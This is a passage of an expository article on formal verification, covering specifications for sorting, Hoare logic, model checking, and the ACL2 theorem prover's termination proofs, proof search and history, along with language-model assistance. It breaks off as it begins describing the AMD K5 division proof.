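# Formal verification of software, and whether theorem proving can extend to the ethics of machine behaviour

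## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software or hardware does what its designers require. An engineer writes the requirement and a description of the system in the same formal language, then proves that the requirement follows from the description, with a computer checking each step. Kaufmann (2019), in *Logical Foundations for the ACL2 Theorem Prover*, names AMD, Intel, IBM and Oracle among the companies that have used ACL2, which he helps develop, for this work.

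The idea of proving that a program is correct took its modern form in the 1960s. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) called programming "an exact science" because one can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text alone. His example was a routine for dividing whole numbers. Some researchers now hope to prove that a robot or a software agent behaves ethically, and whether they can depends first on what a proof about a program establishes.

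### Programs, specifications and models

A program is a text that a computer can execute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* places it partway down a series of levels: the customer's intention, the specification, the algorithm, the source code, the machine code and the physical execution. For example, the customer's intention might be to have a phone app that blocks nuisance calls from call centres. The specification might then require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it at set intervals, check each incoming number against it, and refuse the call if the number is there.

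A specification states precisely what a system must do, and verification requires it to be written in a formal language. A formal model is a mathematical description of the system itself, and the theorems are about this description, not the physical machine. A model and a specification can contain exactly the same information. In the account of Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ in that an engineer corrects a model that doesn't match the system, but corrects the system when it doesn't match the specification.

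### A specification for sorting

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of whole numbers. The obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order. The usual language for making this exact is first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". In first-order logic, "all" and "some" can range over individuals, which here are numbers, positions and lists, but not over properties of lists. The requirement then becomes that for all positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, the number at i is no greater than the number at j.

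A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair out of order. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* gives another example, a program that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on. A theorem prover would rightly accept a proof that either program is correct, because both do all that the specification requires.

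A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. The full specification is that for every list x, sort(x) is in order and is a permutation of x. A program that always returns the empty list fails this for every input except the empty list. The permutation clause is not enough on its own either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

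Exercises in the University of Texas at Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* show that each clause rules out a different fault. Given (7, 5, 2, 3, 6), a faulty program returns (2, 7, 5, 6, 3), which has the right numbers but five pairs out of order. Given (7, 7, 2, 3, 6), another returns (2, 3, 5, 6, 7), which is in order but has lost a 7 and gained a 5. The words "the same number of times" matter when elements repeat, because checking only that each list contains whatever the other contains would accept (2, 7) as a sorted version of (7, 7, 2). *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two-part specification, and can define a permutation by that weaker check for lists without repeated elements.

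Even the two-part specification doesn't limit running time or specify the order of records that share a sorting key, such as two people with the same name in a phone book. A customer who wants those records kept in their original order has to ask for that separately.

### Deducing the property

A proof is a sequence of statements in which each one either is an axiom, which the logic accepts without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. In a sound logic, a theorem is guaranteed to hold only where the axioms hold. Hoare illustrated this with computer arithmetic. A computer has a largest whole number it can represent, and adding 1 to it may give no result, the same number, or zero, depending on the design. A proof that assumes one of these behaviours applies only to machines that behave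 that way.

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets the two-part specification. Below, [] is the empty list and h :: t is a list with first element h and remainder t.

```
insert(x, [])      =  [x]
insert(x, h :: t)  =  x :: h :: t          if x ≤ h
                      h :: insert(x, t)    otherwise

sort([])           =  []
sort(h :: t)       =  insert(h, sort(t))
```

The proof is by induction. One shows that a property holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for a list t, it also holds for t with one more element added to the front. Since every list can be built from the empty list by adding elements this way, the property holds for all lists.

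*Specifications in Practice*, a course chapter with a complete proof in the theorem prover Lean, divides the work much as a person would on paper. It first proves that insert(x, t) contains exactly x and the elements of t, and then that inserting into an ordered list gives an ordered list. For an empty list the result is [x], which is in order. For an ordered list h :: t there are two cases. If x ≤ h, x goes in front of a list that is already in order. Otherwise h stays in front, insert(x, t) is in order by the induction hypothesis, and h is no greater than anything in it, because its elements are just x and the elements of t. The theorem about sort, which covers lists of every length, follows quickly. Sorting h :: t means inserting h into sort(t), which by hypothesis is an ordered permutation of t, so the result is an ordered permutation of h :: t.

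Many programs work by changing the values of variables. For these programs, Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P (the precondition) is true before program Q starts, then R (the postcondition) is true when it finishes. Hoare's division program finds the quotient q and remainder r of x divided by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof, which takes twelve lines in full, rests on the equation x = r + y × q, which stays true throughout. The equation holds at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each pass takes y from r and adds y to y × q, so the sum does not change. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r is smaller than y and is the remainder.

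Hoare's notation covers only runs that finish, a limitation he acknowledged. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever and never returns an answer, yet the theorem remains true. Proving that a program terminates is a separate task.

Nobody would check thousands of such lines by eye, so a program does it, and that program may have faults. Developers have found and fixed soundness bugs, errors that let a false statement pass as proved, in several respected provers. The usual defence is to hand the finished proof to a separate checker, which only has to confirm steps, not find them, and so can be small enough for people to examine closely.

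### Searching every run of a model

The other main form of verification, model checking, uses an algorithm to test a property against every possible run of a formal model, without a proof of this kind. In *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe the method, which they founded in the early 1980s. The model is a finite graph whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. Each state has a list of the facts true in it. The specification is a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

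One example concerns two processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. The formula requires that, at every point in every run, the two processes are not both in their critical sections (the stretches of code that use the resource). A system that lets neither process in would satisfy this, much as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output. A second formula rules this out by requiring that whenever a process starts trying to enter, it eventually enters. If a formula fails, most model checkers print a counterexample, a particular run that ends in the fault, and some engineers use model checking for that feature alone.

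The drawback is the size of the graph. A system of n processes with m states each may have mⁿ states, so ten processes with ten states each may have ten billion. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion and describe ways to contain it, chiefly by leaving inessential detail out of the model or representing large sets of states compactly. Sorting poses a different problem, because lists can have any length and no finite graph holds every run of a sorting program. A model checker could cover all lists of up to, say, eight small numbers, while the induction covers the rest.

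### Testing, and where the proof comes from

Both forms of verification differ from testing, in which someone runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) notes that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, while proofs check it on all possible ones. Testing can therefore reveal bugs but never show that there are none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970. An advantage of testing is that it uses the real machine, whereas a proof is about a model of it, and engineers commonly use both.

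LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* shows the step from testing to proof. Its insertion sort passes checks for order and permutation on a list of nine numbers and on the empty list. The page then gives ACL2 the general theorem, which ACL2 fails to prove with no library of earlier results loaded. One of the goals left unproved is that an element inserted into a list is a member of the resulting list. This is obvious to a human reader, but the prover needs it as a lemma, an auxiliary theorem that it can apply in later proofs.

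An interactive theorem prover checks every step of a formal proof and finds many of the steps itself, while a user or another program supplies the plan. A fully automatic tool, such as a model checker, needs only the model and the property. Kaufmann judges that interactive provers typically handle larger problems than fully automatic tools, but need human help. Clarke and colleagues describe proofs as too hard to construct for large programs, but they are referring to the manual proofs of earlier decades. Language models now provide some of the help that humans used to give. Lahiri cites VeriStruct, a system that used one to verify nearly all the functions in eleven data-structure modules. The prover checks such a proof like any other, so a bad plan wastes time but does not produce a false theorem.

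### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification is the one that was wanted. Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, expresses validation as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" The empty-list program passes verification against the first sorting specification, so the failure is one of validation.

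Experts also make this mistake. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include any of the shared elements.

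An automated check caught the error without needing a program to test. The check takes an input with its correct output, alters the output, and tests whether the specification rejects the altered version. For sorting, it would take the input (3, 1, 2), replace the correct output (1, 2, 3) with the empty list, and find that the specification "the output is in order" still accepts it. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations*, uses another safeguard. It defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions, and the student must prove the definitions equivalent. According to the chapter, this raises confidence in the specification, but "you can't prove that you have the right specification."

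A specification has to be checked against what the user meant, which lies outside the logic. A request to remove duplicates from (1, 2, 3, 2, 4) may mean "keep one copy of each", which gives (1, 2, 3, 4), or "drop whatever is repeated", which gives (1, 3, 4). Only the person who made the request knows which. Lahiri therefore treats the user as the final authority and looks for ways to consult them that take little effort. In a study with 15 professional developers, having them approve or reject sample tests raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

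### Properties about what a machine ought to do

An engineer can verify the property "the robot stops within two metres". The engineer expresses it as a formula that is true if, in every run of a model, the robot comes to rest at most two metres from where it received the stop signal. The model includes assumptions about the robot's speed, its brakes and the grip of the floor, any of which may be wrong. The customer may also have meant two metres from the nearest person, but they can say so, and the engineer can check with a tape measure whether a given robot complied.

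"The robot treats people fairly" is a normative property, which concerns what a system ought, may or must not do rather than what it does. Logicians express such properties in deontic logics, which have operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Notation is only part of the difficulty, because fair treatment by a hospital robot might mean serving patients in order of arrival, serving the sickest first, or giving everyone equal time. An engineer could formalise any of these rules and perhaps prove that the robot complies. But the first two conflict when the sickest patient arrives last, and someone has to choose between them.

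Asking the customer does not settle that choice, although it settled the meaning of "remove duplicates". Ordinary software is validated against the user's intention, but in ethics that intention is itself open to judgment. A hospital owner may want the robot to serve the richest patients first, and may say so clearly. A robot whose specification matched that intention exactly would still be unfair.

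Whether theorem proving can extend to the ethics of machine behaviour is two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether anyone can prove that a machine follows a given ethical code. The second is whether the code is right, and whether a proof could establish that.

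## How ACL2 proves a program correct

ACL2 is a programming language, a first-order logic and an interactive theorem prover in one system. Its name stands for "A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp". Common Lisp is a general-purpose programming language, and "applicative" means that ACL2 uses only the subset without side effects. Users write both the program and the property to be proved in this subset, and the procedure is the same whether the property is that a list comes out sorted or that a robot never breaks a certain rule.

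### Programs as functions

In Lisp, the name of a function comes first inside the brackets, so (+ 3 4) is 7. The function cons puts an element on the front of a list, as the sign :: did in the insertion sort above. The function car returns the first element of a list, cdr returns the rest, and endp tests whether the list has ended. This definition joins two lists:

```
(defun app (x y)
  (if (endp x)
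      y
      (cons (car x) (app (cdr x) y))))
```

Joining x to y gives y if x is empty. Otherwise it gives the first element of x, followed by the result of joining the rest of x to y. For example, joining (1 2) to (3 4) gives (1 2 3 4).

The output of an ACL2 function depends only on its arguments. Equal inputs therefore give equal outputs, which Manolios (2024) calls the rule of Leibniz in *Reasoning About Programs*, a textbook for first-year students. The rule does not hold in Java, where a function can count its calls and return a different number each time. Because it holds in ACL2, the prover can replace any expression with an equal one, as in school algebra, and most of its work consists of such replacements.

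ACL2 functions are also total, meaning that they have a value for every input. The first element of the empty list is nil by axiom, and nil is the symbol Lisp uses for both the empty list and "false". If x is the number 7, app returns y, because endp treats anything that isn't a pair as the end of a list. As a result, many theorems about app don't need to assume that its arguments are lists.

### Why a definition needs a termination proof

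When ACL2 accepts the definition of app, it adds an axiom stating that, for all x and y, (app x y) equals the body of the definition. If it did this for every definition, the logic would be inconsistent. Manolios gives the example of a function f, from natural numbers to natural numbers, with this definition:

```
f(x) = 1 + f(x)
```

A computer that ran f would keep calling f forever. As an axiom, however, the equation means that f(1) is a natural number one greater than itself, and subtracting f(1) from both sides gives 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so ACL2 could then prove anything, including that a program which always returns the empty list is a correct sorting program.

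ACL2 therefore checks each definition against a set of conditions called the definitional principle. The function's name must be new, its parameters must be distinct, and its body must not mention any other variables. Without that last condition, someone could define f(x) = y, set y first to true and then to false, and conclude that true equals false. ACL2 must also prove that the function terminates on every input. According to the ACL2 manual page *About the Admission of Recursive Definitions*, the termination proof and the syntax checks together ensure that some function satisfies the definition. Because such a function exists, adding the definition as an axiom can't introduce a contradiction.

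The termination condition is stricter than consistency requires. By default, ACL2 rejects the definition f(x) = f(x) because evaluating it would also never end, even though the axiom it would add cannot cause a contradiction, since everything equals itself.

Some useful programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run forever. Manolios points out that these tend to have an endless outer loop of actions that each finish. An ACL2 user can model such a system with a function that takes a starting state and a number n, and returns the state after n steps. This function terminates because n decreases with each recursive call, and a theorem about all n covers every state in the endless run.

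### Termination measures

A termination measure is a quantity that falls at each recursive call and cannot fall forever. For app, the length of x is a measure, because app calls itself only when x is non-empty, and it does so on the rest of x, which is one element shorter. ACL2 tries the size of an argument by default, so the user doesn't have to supply a measure here.

Other functions need more thought. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give this example, in which x and y are integers:

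```
f(x, y)  =  []                 if x < 0
            f(x + y, y − 1)    otherwise
```

The expression (y + 1)² + 2x works as a measure. When f calls itself, it replaces x with x + y and y with y − 1, which changes the measure to y² + 2x + 2y, exactly 1 less. The measure is never negative before such a call, because x is then at least 0. Neither x nor y works alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 2, the values of x are 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 and −4, which rise before they fall. The value of y always falls, but it has no lowest possible value.

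A measure shows that a function finishes, but not how long it takes. The usual recursive definition of the Fibonacci numbers has the measure n, but each call with n ≥ 2 makes two more calls, and the running time grows exponentially with n.

Natural numbers are not always convenient as measures. Ackermann's function, a standard example in the theory of computation, has this definition:

```
A(0, n)  =  n + 1
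A(m, 0)  =  A(m − 1, 1)                if m > 0
A(m, n)  =  A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))      if m > 0 and n > 0
```

In the last line, the outer call lowers m by 1, but its second argument may be enormous. For example, A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Each call still lowers the pair (m, n) in dictionary order, which compares the first numbers, and then the second numbers only if the first are equal.

ACL2 handles such cases with ordinals, which extend the natural numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every natural number. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later by ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. A measure in ACL2 can be any ordinal below ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The measure for Ackermann's function is ω·m + n. Lowering m by 1 always lowers this ordinal, however large n becomes, because ω exceeds every natural number.

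No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. From ω, for instance, any step down leads to a natural number n, and from there at most n more steps are possible. The soundness of ACL2 rests partly on this fact, which its developers justify with a mathematical argument in ACL2's *A proof that o< is well-founded on o-ps*. Few programs need ordinals near ε₀. According to ACL2's manual, many other inductive provers support only dictionary order on natural numbers, which is enough for Ackermann's function.

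### Proving that joining lists is associative

A termination proof also justifies induction. If a property of lists passed both the base case and the induction step but still failed for some lists, one of those lists would have the smallest measure. It couldn't be empty, because the base case covers the empty list. The property would hold for the rest of the list, which has a smaller measure, so by the induction step it would hold for the whole list too, which is a contradiction. ACL2 derives an induction scheme like this from every recursive function it accepts.

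A small theorem shows the scheme at work. If someone joins a to b and then joins the result to c, the outcome should be the same as joining a to the result of joining b to c. An ACL2 user would enter:

```
(defthm associativity-of-app
  (equal (app (app a b) c)
         (app a (app b c))))
```

Since `app` copies its first argument, the first form copies `a` twice and the second copies it once. A programmer who knows from the theorem that the two forms are equal can choose the more efficient one.

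The proof is easier to read in the notation of the sorting example, where the axiom for app becomes two equations:

```
app([], y)      =  y
app(h :: t, y)  =  h :: app(t, y)
```

The induction is on a. In the base case, a is empty. The first equation reduces the left side, app(app([], b), c), to app(b, c). It also reduces the right side, app([], app(b, c)), to app(b, c).

In the induction step a is h :: t, and the induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for t:

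```
app(app(t, b), c)  =  app(t, app(b, c))
```

The left side of the theorem then becomes the right side in four replacements:

```
app(app(h :: t, b), c)
  =  app(h :: app(t, b), c)       second equation
  =  h :: app(app(t, b), c)       second equation
  =  h :: app(t, app(b, c))       induction hypothesis
  =  app(h :: t, app(b, c))       second equation, right to left
```

This kind of replacement is called rewriting. ACL2 doesn't use the h :: t notation, so it also needs the axioms that the first element of (cons x y) is x and that the rest is y.

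*Computer-Aided Reasoning* (Kaufmann et al., 2000) prints ACL2's record of this proof, which took 0.04 seconds. The user gave only the three lines above, and ACL2 chose the induction itself. It collected three candidate inductions from the calls to app in the formula. Two were on a, and ACL2 merged them. It discarded the third, an induction on b, as flawed, because b is also the second argument of app(a, b), and the definition of app takes only its first argument apart. Replacing b with h :: t would leave app(a, h :: t), which neither equation simplifies.

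When a function recurs in an unusual way, its induction scheme is unusual too. In the scheme for the function f with the measure (y + 1)² + 2x, when x is at least 0, one may assume the property for (x + y, y − 1) while proving it for (x, y).

### Statements with "all" and "some"

The theorem about app has no "for all" in front of it because ACL2 lets a, b and c stand for anything, which amounts to one "for all" at the front of the formula. For other uses of "all" and "some", users usually write recursive functions. For example, a user can state that a list is in order by defining a function that goes through the list and compares neighbours. *A Theorem Prover for a Computational Logic* (Boyer and Moore, 1990) states that every whole number has a unique prime factorisation by defining a function that computes the factors and another that tests whether two lists are permutations of each other.

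When a search would have to cover infinitely many objects, ACL2 can instead introduce a function that picks a witness. According to ACL2's manual, the axiom for this function is that if any value makes a given formula true, the value the function picks makes it true. The statement "there is a y such that p(x, y)" then becomes p(x, w(x)), where w is the new function. "For all y, p(x, y)" becomes the same formula, except that this w picks a counterexample if there is one. According to ACL2's *DEFUN SK*, a statement that nests "some" inside "all" takes two definitions, and the mathematician David Hilbert already knew the method.

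The axiom guarantees that a suitable value exists without giving a way to compute it, so these functions are useful in proofs but not as programs. According to the manual page *TUTORIAL4-DEFUN-SK-EXAMPLE*, ACL2 "provides only very limited support for reasoning about quantifiers", and many users avoid them.

### How the prover searches for a proof

ACL2 keeps a pool of formulas that it still has to prove, beginning with the user's conjecture. It takes out a formula and tries six techniques in a fixed order, with induction last. If a technique applies, it either proves the formula outright or replaces it with others that together imply it, and these go into the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. ACL2's developers call this arrangement the waterfall.

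Kaufmann et al. illustrate all six techniques with a function that reverses a list:

```
rev([])      =  []
rev(h :: t)  =  app(rev(t), [h])
```

The theorem is that rev(rev(a)) = a whenever a is a true list, meaning one that ends in nil. Lisp also allows lists that end in something else, such as (1 2 3 . 4), which ends in 4. Reversing that list twice gives (1 2 3), so the theorem needs the condition.

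None of the first five techniques applies to the conjecture, so ACL2 starts an induction on `a`. This gives a base case, a main step, and a small extra case in which ACL2 must show that the rest of a true list is also a true list. The main step assumes that reversing the rest of `a` twice leaves it unchanged. ACL2 then transforms the main step as follows.

1. **Simplification** rewrites the formula with definitions and earlier theorems, and applies built-in procedures for propositional logic and arithmetic. Here it expands the inner rev and leaves the goal rev(app(rev(cdr(a)), [car(a)])) = a.
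2. **Destructor elimination** replaces a with a1 :: a2, so that car(a) becomes a1 and cdr(a) becomes a2. The goal is now rev(app(rev(a2), [a1])) = a1 :: a2, and the hypothesis is rev(rev(a2)) = a2.
3. **Use of equivalences** takes the hypothesis and replaces a2 on the right side of the goal with rev(rev(a2)), then discards the hypothesis. The goal becomes rev(app(rev(a2), [a1])) = a1 :: rev(rev(a2)).
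4. **Generalisation** finds rev(a2) on both sides and replaces it with a new variable, rv. This gives rev(app(rv, [a1])) = a1 :: rev(rv).
5. **Elimination of irrelevance** drops the condition that a2 is a true list, because a2 no longer appears anywhere else.
6. **Induction**, this time on rv, proves the result.

The formula at the end of step 4 is a useful lemma in its own right. It means that putting an element at the end of a list and then reversing the list gives the same result as reversing the list and then putting the element at the front. The user never mentioned this lemma, and Kaufmann et al. know of no proof of the theorem without a comparable one. ACL2 found the whole proof in 0.13 seconds.

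Steps 3 to 5 may each replace a formula with a stronger one, which may be false even if the original is true. In that case ACL2 wastes time on a goal that has no proof. It doesn't prove anything false, however, because the stronger formula implies the original.

### Supplying a lemma

The search for a proof often fails. A user can't steer ACL2 during an attempt, only stop it, so they have to read the record afterwards and look for a goal that should have been provable. The fix is usually to add a lemma, as it was for the insertion sort that ACL2 could not verify without a library.

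The following is a standard exercise. The function rev is slow on long lists, because each call of app goes through the list again. A programmer would prefer this version, which collects the answer in a second argument:

```
rev2([], acc)      =  acc
rev2(h :: t, acc)  =  rev2(t, h :: acc)
```

The programmer wants to prove that rev2(x, []) = rev(x). Using induction on x, the programmer assumes that rev2(t, []) = rev(t) and has to prove that rev2(t, [h]) = app(rev(t), [h]). The assumption doesn't help, because it covers only an empty second argument, and the second argument in the goal is [h].

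A user who looks at this goal may notice that rev2 puts the reversed list in front of whatever the second argument holds. That suggests a more general lemma:

```
rev2(x, acc)  =  app(rev(x), acc)
```

The induction that comes from rev2 changes both arguments, so its hypothesis is the lemma for t and h :: acc. The left side of the goal, rev2(t, h :: acc), equals app(rev(t), h :: acc) by the hypothesis. The right side, app(app(rev(t), [h]), acc), equals app(rev(t), app([h], acc)) by the associativity theorem, and this simplifies to the same expression as the left side. With acc empty, the lemma gives rev2(x, []) = app(rev(x), []). A second small lemma, that appending the empty list to a true list leaves it unchanged, finishes the proof.

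ACL2 stores a proved theorem as a rule for later use, most commonly a rewrite rule. For example, it uses the associativity theorem to replace expressions of the form app(app(a, b), c) with app(a, app(b, c)), but not the reverse. How a user states a theorem therefore matters, because logically equivalent statements can produce different rules. Users can also switch rules off or give a hint about which induction to try. Kaufmann et al. describe designing such rules as the user's main activity.

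A failed proof may also mean that the conjecture is false, for example if the user forgot to require a true list in the theorem about rev. A bad choice of lemmas can't lead ACL2 to accept a false conjecture, because ACL2 has to prove each lemma before using it. *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*, a history of ACL2's predecessor, states that "the user cannot imperil the soundness of the system." The exception is when a user adds an axiom without proof, which Boyer and Moore call cheating.

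### Running a definition and reasoning about it

The definition of app is also an ordinary program, so a user can run it on examples before trying to prove anything, and often finds mistakes that way. The prover runs functions too. In the proof about rev, it settled part of the base case by computing the reverse of the empty list.

The program and the axiom have to give the same answer. If a program takes the first element of the number 7, ACL2's axioms give the answer nil, but a Common Lisp system may stop with an error or behave unpredictably. ACL2 deals with this through guards, which are conditions that the user places on a function's inputs. Once ACL2 has proved that every call inside a program meets the guard of the function it calls, the program can run directly in Common Lisp on any input that meets its own guard and give the answers that the axioms require.

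ACL2 also lets users run a function without proving that it terminates, by defining it in program mode. ACL2's manual gives the example of a factorial function, which can be run but recurses until it hits an error if its input is −1. In program mode the function adds no axioms, so the prover can't even deduce that the factorial of 3 is 6. To reason about the function, the user has to convert it to logic mode, which requires the termination proof.

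Speed was the main reason for building ACL2 on Common Lisp. The earlier prover Nqthm had its own version of Lisp, and *Industrial Use of ACL2* (Moore and Heule, 2017) names its slow execution as the main obstacle to industrial use. Some features of Common Lisp needed careful treatment because they change data in place. In ACL2's logic, changing an element of an array produces a new array and leaves the old one as it was. The implementation is still nearly as fast as changing the array in place, as long as the program doesn't use the old version again.

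### Comparison with Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are also widely used interactive provers, and their logics are more expressive than ACL2's. Isabelle's most common logic is higher-order, so its variables can range over functions and properties as well as individuals. Rocq and Lean use dependent type theory, in which a function's type can include its specification. For example, the type of a sorting function can require the output to be an ordered permutation of the input.

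Suppose map(g, x) applies a function g to each element of a list x. In Isabelle, a user can state in one theorem that, for every g, mapping g over two joined lists gives the same result as mapping it over each list and joining the results. ACL2's variables are first-order, so they can't stand for functions. The user can instead prove the theorem for an unspecified g, then transfer it to particular functions through a rule called functional instantiation.

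Moore and Heule report that industrial users rarely complain about the limits of first-order logic. Users complain most often that ACL2 doesn't run programs fast enough, then that it is inconvenient as a scripting language and lacks graphics. The rarity of complaints about the logic is limited evidence that first-order logic is enough, because people who needed a richer logic would probably have chosen another prover.

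In return for its simpler logic, ACL2 needs less guidance from the user. A Rocq or Lean user typically writes a script that names the main steps, including the induction, though both systems have automatic tactics. Isabelle has strong automation for many goals, and its Sledgehammer tool searches the library for relevant lemmas and passes them to external provers. ACL2 attempts the whole proof, including any inductions, from the theorem alone. Boyer and Moore attribute much of this approach's success to the lack of quantifiers. Users have to write recursive functions instead, and each function implicitly hints at which induction to use. Boyer and Moore call the heuristic that uses these hints "startlingly successful".

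ACL2 users must trust more code than users of Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. Each of those three systems has a kernel, a small checker that confirms every step of a proof, so a fault elsewhere in the system shouldn't let a false theorem pass. ACL2 has no kernel, so its simplifier and its other techniques all have to be right. In 2019, Kaufmann put the source code at about 11 megabytes, although not all of this affects soundness. Users can write new proof techniques in ACL2 and have ACL2 verify them, which limits the problem because these extensions don't add to the code that must be trusted. Other researchers have gone further and used provers to verify provers.

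All four systems need protection against definitions like f(x) = 1 + f(x). Medley and Manolios note that Rocq and Lean also require functions in their logics to terminate. Both systems accept recursion on ever smaller parts of the input more or less automatically, and let the user supply a measure for other cases.

### From Edinburgh to version 8.7

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began working together in Edinburgh in 1971. The automatic provers of the time mostly used a method called resolution, and could not do induction. They could prove that a particular list has length 3, but not that joining any two lists gives a list whose length is the sum of theirs. Researchers who wanted to verify programs often assumed such facts as axioms. Boyer and Moore built a prover for a small dialect of Lisp. It could find inductions itself, by checking where the evaluation of recursive functions could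 not continue.

The machine they used had 64 kilobytes of memory, shared between eight users, and stored files on paper tape. In July 1973 the prover took 57 seconds to show that insertion sort produces ordered output. It used three inductions and generated a lemma that a person would also use, that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves the list in order. The proof of the other half of the specification, that sorting preserves the number of times each element occurs, came some months later.

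Users could not guide that prover. According to Boyer and Moore, the earliest version could prove nothing much harder than the correctness of insertion sort or the associativity of multiplication. In 1974 they let it use proved lemmas as rewrite rules, which made the user responsible for planning each proof. Later versions, known as Nqthm, checked Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1986 and Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, a central result of number theory, in 1990. By then Boyer and Moore thought of their system as more of a proof checker than a theorem prover.

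Boyer and Moore started ACL2 in 1989. Matt Kaufmann joined in 1993 and Boyer left in 1995. ACL2 is written mostly in its own language, and in 1990 only 43,000 of the roughly 1.5 million characters in its source code were outside the part that its logic covers. It was first used in industry in 1993, and proofs about AMD's processors soon followed. Boyer, Moore and Kaufmann received the Association for Computing Machinery's Software System Award for the whole family of provers in 2005.

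Kaufmann and Moore have retired from the University of Texas at Austin but still develop ACL2. *What's New in the ACL2 System* (Kaufmann and Moore, 2025) counts 211 items in the release notes for version 8.6, which came out in October 2024. The current release, version 8.7, is dated 20 March 2026 (Kaufmann and Moore, 2026, *ACL2 Version 8.7*). Users maintain a library for ACL2 that already held more than 500,000 theorems, definitions and other entries in 2019. A separate group led by Manolios develops the ACL2 Sedan, or ACL2s, which extends ACL2 with more automation for termination proofs and a tool that searches for counterexamples.

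### Language models and ACL2

Finding a termination measure suits a language model because it takes some creativity and the prover can check the answer. Medley and Manolios tested two open-weight models on this task with ACL2s. The model proposes a measure, and ACL2s tries to prove that the measure decreases at each recursive call. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for a counterexample. The model then tries again, given either the counterexample or details of the failed proof.

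On 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions, the better model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems, compared with 65% and 63% for ACL2s' built-in analysis. One of the harder problems was a function of two natural numbers, a and b, that replaces a with 3a and b with 2b as long as a is positive and less than b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time. In two of twenty attempts, the model proposed 3b/a, rounded down, as the measure, with 0 for the cases where the function stops. This works because b/a is greater than 1 whenever the function calls itself, so 3b/a falls by more than 1 and the rounded value also falls.

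Many of these problems were public, so a model could have memorised the answers. Medley and Manolios therefore made new problems by combining functions, for example by joining two unrelated functions with a switch that decides which one runs. The model often failed on a combination even when it could solve each part alone, and explaining how the combination worked didn't help much. The built-in analysis is good at separating a function into its loops, so in the best arrangement ACL2s found the loops it could not handle, the model supplied measures for them, and ACL2s assembled the final proof. This solved 39% more problems than the best model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone.

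Both models did best when the feedback showed why their latest attempt had failed but left out the history of earlier attempts. *LLMs Take Logic And Computation*, a talk at the 2025 ACL2 workshop, includes a similar case in which ChatGPT failed to find a measure when the user left out the contents of the error messages. Medley and Manolios chose models that run on a single graphics processor so that others could repeat the experiment, and stronger models would probably do better.

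Work on whole ACL2 proofs is less advanced. In version 8.6, ACL2's library gained a tool that deliberately breaks existing proofs and records the results as training data for machine learning. Language models have already written long proofs in other systems. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler, which the model Opus 4.6 wrote in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand.

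## What has been proved about real processors and software

One of ACL2's first large industrial proofs was about division. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers incorrectly, a bug that cost Intel $475 million, according to Manolios in *Refinement and Theorem Proving*. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) was about to manufacture a competing processor, the K5, and its designers had just replaced their tested division hardware with a program. In 1995 AMD hired Computational Logic, the company where Moore and Kaufmann were developing ACL2, to prove this program correct.

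### How the K5 divides

*A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) sets out the division program in 32 lines. The program is microcode, a sequence of simple operations that the processor runs to carry out a division instruction. Lynch, an AMD engineer, had designed the algorithm.

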